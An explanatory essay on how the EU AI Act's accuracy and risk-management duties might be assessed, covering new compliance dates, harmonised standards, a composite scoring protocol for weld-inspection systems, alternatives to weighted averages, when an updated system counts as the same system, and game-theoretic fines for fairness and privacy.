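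Suppose the provider of a medical test decides that the test may miss at most 5% of people with a disease, and tries it on 200 people who have the disease. If only the measured rate matters, the test may miss up to 10. If the provider must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, it may miss at most four. A test that misses eight is therefore acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

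Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the evaluation of a system into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on and where to set the thresholds. They argue that each choice involves both a technical decision and a judgement about which errors matter. Their example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app that never detected it could be roughly as accurate. The duty to declare accuracy would not expose this problem, but the duty to justify the metric might.

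They also warn that providers may fall back on comparing models with one another, the usual practice in machine learning. A model can outperform every other model on a benchmark and still be too inaccurate for use in a hospital.

### New dates and late standards

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems from their original general date of 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates will not move even if the technical standards are late again.

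Late standards were one reason for the delay. The Act follows the usual EU approach to product safety, in which the law sets the required result and *harmonised standards* describe how to achieve it. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it fits the Act, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal duty. Providers can also show compliance in other ways.

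The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission has since listed it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which governs how a provider organises its work. It gives no such presumption for Article 9 or Article 15, so a provider that follows it must separately show that its system's risk is acceptable and its accuracy appropriate.

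The standards on those subjects are unfinished. CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft on risk management for comment in May 2026 (*AI Risk Management* (2026)). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists it as under development, along with the first part of a standard on trustworthiness. The second part will cover accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select and document metrics but not how much error is acceptable. Standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements, and the Act covers too many different uses for one figure to suit them all. Article 15 also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but it is unclear whether anyone is developing them.

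Attempts to speed up work on the standards have reduced the opportunities to correct a draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard could skip its final vote if the public comment stage had a positive result. If it does, they will deal with the comments in the next version, so a valid objection to a method of measurement might not change the first edition. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, called for more openness in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

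### A composite score for inspecting welds

Standards may specify how a provider should measure each property, but someone still has to combine the results. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, describes every step of one method for doing this. In 2025, the organisers of a competition used it to rank entries, not to check compliance with the Act. The competing systems classify photographs of welds as "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown".

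| Attribute | What the tests measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors, their cost and the system's speed on ordinary images | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty | Whether the system's probabilities are accurate and useful | 0.15 |
| Robustness | Results on images with added blur, rotation, movement or changes in light | 0.25 |
| Monitoring | Whether the system notices images too poor to judge | 0.20 |
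| Generalisation | Results on types of weld that were not in the training data | 0.05 |
| Drift | Results as the images gradually get worse | 0.05 |

The protocol has five steps:

1. Measure several things for each attribute.
2. Convert each measurement to a score between 0 and 1.
3. Combine these into one score per attribute.
4. Rescale the attribute scores so that, for most attributes, a poor system gets about 0.1 and a good one about 0.9.
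5. Take the weighted average of the six scores.

Each step involves judgements about what matters. To measure performance, for example, the organisers assigned a cost to every combination of weld and answer.

| | System answers KO | System answers OK | System answers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Weld is sound | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

Accepting a defective weld costs 100 times as much as rejecting a sound one. These costs also determine the best operating point. If p is the probability that a weld is defective, answering "OK" has an expected cost of 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p), and answering "unknown" has an expected cost of 41p + 20(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.66%, and a similar calculation shows that "unknown" and "KO" are equal when p is 41%. To minimise the expected cost, a system should accept a weld ("OK") if p is below 0.66%, reject it ("KO")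 if p is above 41%, and otherwise answer "unknown".

Later steps weaken this choice. Before an adjustment for speed, the cost makes up only 40% of the performance score. The other 60% comes from a standard machine-learning measure, which since June 2025 has been the F1 score. F1 treats a missed defect and a false alarm as equally bad. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. In the protocol's check of the system's probabilities, the text gives defective welds 80% of the weight, but the formula gives them 20%.

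The final weights can decide which system wins. Consider two invented systems with these attribute scores after rescaling.

| Attribute | Weight | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Drift | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
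| **Weighted average** | | **0.77** | **0.77** |

The systems tie, although X is much less robust. Changing the weights would break the tie, even if both systems stayed the same. If the organisers moved 0.05 of the weight from performance to robustness, X would drop to about 0.75 and Y would win. If they moved 0.05 the other way, X would rise to 0.79 and win.

The attribute scores also have sampling uncertainty. If each score had an independent standard error of 0.02, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would be about 0.026, slightly more than the effect of changing the weights. More test images would shrink this margin but would not help anyone choose the weights.

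A weighted average fixes in advance how much of a gain in one attribute makes up for a loss in another. Here, a gain of 1 point in robustness always makes up for a loss of 0.83 points in performance. In a factory, a fall in robustness from 0.5 to 0.4 might be much more serious than a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, but both lower the average by the same amount. High scores can also hide a complete failure. A system with perfect scores on the first four attributes and zero on generalisation and drift would get 0.90, about the same as the protocol's example of a "good" system.

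Rescaling can change the exchange rates as much as the weights do. Suppose the organisers map a raw robustness score of 0.5 to 0.1 and a raw score of 0.9 to 0.9, and use straight lines to join these points to each other and to the ends of the scale. Raising the raw score from 0.6 to 0.7 then adds 0.2 to the rescaled score, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds only 0.02.

The organisers adjusted the scaling and the weights after a warm-up round, using invented reference systems. They checked, for example, that a perfect system scored 100% and that one that always answered "OK" scored very low. This is a useful test for errors in the formulas, but it can't show that the weights are right, because a perfect system scores 100% under any weights that add up to 1. A regulator using such a score would have to fix the weights before seeing real results, because otherwise it could pick weights that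 made a particular system win.

### Thresholds, worst scores and full profiles

An assessor can instead require a minimum score on every attribute, judge each system by its worst score, or publish all the scores without combining them. The two invented systems show how much the choice of rule affects the verdict.

| Rule | System X | System Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol's weights | 0.77 | 0.77 | Tie |
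| Equal weights | 0.79 | 0.75 | X |
| Worst score | 0.50 | 0.70 | Y |
| At least 0.60 on every attribute | Fails | Passes | Y |
| At least 0.75 on every attribute | Fails | Fails | Neither |

**Minimum thresholds** prevent a strong result on one attribute from making up for an unacceptable result on another. Article 9 requires the residual risk from each hazard to be acceptable, so thresholds fit it better than an average does. But a provider gains nothing by exceeding a threshold, and each additional threshold gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. If a system has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, its chance of passing all six is only 74%. An assessor who wants good systems to pass must either run larger tests or set the thresholds somewhat below the level a good system achieves.

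**A worst-score rule** also prevents compensation, and unlike thresholds it ranks the systems. But it uses only the weakest attribute's score. A system scoring 0.71 on everything would beat Y, although Y is much better on three attributes and only slightly worse on the others. The rule also depends on the scaling, since it treats 0.7 for robustness as equal to 0.7 for drift. Measurement error tends to make the worst score too low, which is the optimiser's curse in reverse. If six attributes are equally good, the lowest measured score is on average about 1.27 standard errors below the true value.

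**Publishing the whole profile** lets each buyer apply its own priorities. A factory with poor lighting might choose Y for its robustness, while one that often introduces new types of weld might choose X. An assessor can make a profile easier to use by stating which weights would favour each system. Here, X wins when

0.15 × performance weight + 0.2 × (monitoring + generalisation + drift weights)

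is greater than

0.2 × uncertainty weight + 0.3 × robustness weight.

However, regulators have to decide whether a system may go on sale, and a profile alone isn't enough for that. They also need thresholds for the properties that the law protects. They can still publish the profile so that buyers can choose among the systems that pass.

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, takes a similar approach in its catalogue for assessing AI. The assessor examines fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, security and privacy separately, then considers the conflicts between them in a final step. The assessor must justify accepting a trade-off rather than settle it automatically with a weighted average. Two assessors may still reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

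### When is an updated system still the same system?

Assessors are most tempted to use a single score when they have to follow a system over time. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the new duties apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider may therefore have a strong incentive to argue that an update has not significantly changed its system's design.

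In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) proposes that an AI system remains the same system only if its function, *trustworthiness profile* and *trustworthiness level* all stay the same. The profile is the set of requirements the system must meet in its setting. The level combines how well the system meets those requirements into one figure.

Ferrario describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it on new data and adds fairness constraints. Its accuracy stays stable, so an assessor who looked only at accuracy would miss the change, but some clinicians no longer regard it as the same system. Unless the provider planned for such changes in its original documentation, the clinicians are probably right by Ferrario's test, because the new constraints change the profile.

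Another of his examples shows how a combined figure can mislead. A company offers two equally accurate border-control systems and charges more for one because it has a higher "system operational adequacy" index. The index is higher only because that system is faster, but airport passengers are queuing anyway. A buyer who saw the separate measurements could decide that the extra speed was not worth paying for.

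The test needs a tolerance, because two measurements of the same unchanged system will almost never give exactly the same level. As with Upstart's alternatives, the provider and the assessor would have to agree in advance on how large a change matters, then collect enough data to detect it. ETSI, another European standards body, has a specification for continuous auditing, in which an assessor repeats the measurements while the system is in use. Frequent checks can catch a decline sooner, but they also make it more likely that chance variation will be mistaken for a real change.

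### Setting fines from the frontier

A threshold has little effect if a developer would rather pay the fine for missing it. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses game theory to work out how large the fine should be. The game has three players: a developer who wants the most accurate model, a fairness regulator who wants to keep the gap between groups below a limit, and a privacy regulator who wants to keep the privacy parameter ε below another limit.

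When the regulators move first, each round of the game goes as follows:

1. The regulators announce their limits.
2. The developer releases a model.
3. The regulators measure its fairness gap and ε, and fine the developer in proportion to any excess over the limits.
4. The developer takes the fines into account when it chooses its next model.

The developer chooses the model that minimises

error + λ_fair × C_fair × fairness excess + λ_priv × C_priv × privacy excess.

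Each C is the fine for one unit of excess. Each λ converts a fine into the amount of error the developer would accept to avoid it.

An invented example, limited to fairness, shows how the frontier determines the fine. The regulator allows a fairness gap of 4 points, and the developer can build four models. The last three columns show each model's error plus its fine, when the fine is worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 points of error for each point of gap above 4.

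| Gap | Error | Total with a fine of 0.1 | Total with a fine of 0.5 | Total with a fine of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.0 | **10.8** | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 11.2 | 11.4 | **12.2** | 12.6 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 | **12.4** |

The developer chooses the lowest total in each column, shown in bold. With the smallest fine, it does nothing to reduce the gap and accepts the fine. With the middle one, it narrows the gap but still misses the limit. It complies only if the fine is worth more than 0.6 points of error, which is the exchange rate between the last two models. The fine therefore works like the Lagrange multiplier in the training of chat models, which turned a cap on harm into a penalty.

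Yaghini and colleagues warn that too high a fine could drive developers away. In the example, a compliant developer pays nothing however high the fine, so the danger comes from measurement errors. If the regulator's estimate of the gap has a standard error of 2 points, a model exactly at the limit will appear to exceed it half the time. Its average measured excess will be about 0.8 points. Raising the fine tenfold would make the undeserved penalty ten times as large. A regulator could avoid most of it by fining only an excess larger than the margin of error.

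### What the regulator has to know

To calculate the right fine, the regulator needs to know the frontier and how the developer weighs money against accuracy. Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that only the developer knows how it weighs the two. In their simulation, they assume that all the players share a frontier, which they calculate beforehand by training many models with different levels of fairness and privacy. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the regulators and the developer draw their data from the same source, such as images of human faces, even if their datasets differ.

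This assumption is plausible for faces but much less so for lending. Upstart's Monitor needed confidential borrower data and access to the company's own systems to find two alternative models. A regulator with only public data might get the exchange rate badly wrong. Suppose it thought closing the last 2 points of the gap would raise the error by 0.6 points, when it would really raise it by 1.2. The regulator would then set the fine at about half the necessary level. Requiring providers to document the models they rejected would give the regulator better information, but it might also give providers a reason to search less for alternatives.

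The regulator also has to measure the excess. It can estimate a fairness gap by testing the finished model, but Yaghini and colleagues consider it almost impossible to estimate ε from a reasonable number of outside tests. Their simulated regulator instead trains its own models on similar data and infers how much privacy loss the task requires. That doesn't show whether a particular developer added as much noise as it claims, so a real regulator would still need a privacy audit.

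In simulations with a model that classifies faces by gender, the privacy regulator could enforce an ε that was 4.0 lower on average if the regulators announced their limits first. ε limits how far an attacker's odds can rise, and lowering it by 4.0 makes that limit about 55 times tighter.

The AI Act is closer to the game in which the developer moves first. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, the provider decides what that means for its system, and the authorities may challenge the decision later. If the simulation's result holds in practice, authorities could get better protection by publishing numerical limits for particular uses before providers build their systems. But one result for gender classification is weak evidence about medical devices or credit. The regulators in the simulation also knew the frontier, and a limit set without that knowledge could be impossible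 to meet.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable?

Yaghini and colleagues write that accuracy, fairness, privacy and similar aims "invariably" involve trade-offs. Some conflicts follow from how the aims are defined. Suppose 10% of borrowers in one group default and 30% in another, and a model flags 80% of the future defaulters and 10% of the other borrowers in both groups. The error rates are equal, but 47% of the flagged borrowers in the first group will default, compared with 77% in the second. A lender could change its thresholds to make these two figures equal, but the error rates would then differ. No model can equalise both the error rates and the share of flagged borrowers who default unless the groups have the same default rate or the predictions are perfect.

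Strong differential privacy also conflicts by definition with learning facts that appear in only one record.

Other conflicts come from the data or from a poor search. Suppose a lender's past records come from a town where a large factory closed, so living in one district predicts default. Dropping the district from the model narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy on the old records from 90% to 88%. After new employers arrive, the district no longer predicts default. The model that uses it is now 85% accurate and the fairer model is still 88% accurate, so the apparent conflict between fairness and accuracy existed only in the old data.

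A *causal model* could remove this kind of conflict. It represents what would happen to the outcome if one factor changed, so it would link default to losing a job rather than to the district. It could be fairer without being less accurate if the lender knows who has lost a job. But several causal models can fit the same records equally well, and a wrong one could make the predictions worse. A causal model also can't help with the first example, because that conflict depends only on the default rates and the error rates.

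When a provider records a trade-off under Annex IV, an assessor should ask what causes it. If the trade-off follows from how the measures are defined, the provider has to justify its operating point. If it appears only in the provider's data, the assessor can ask for a wider search or a test on people from another place or a later period.
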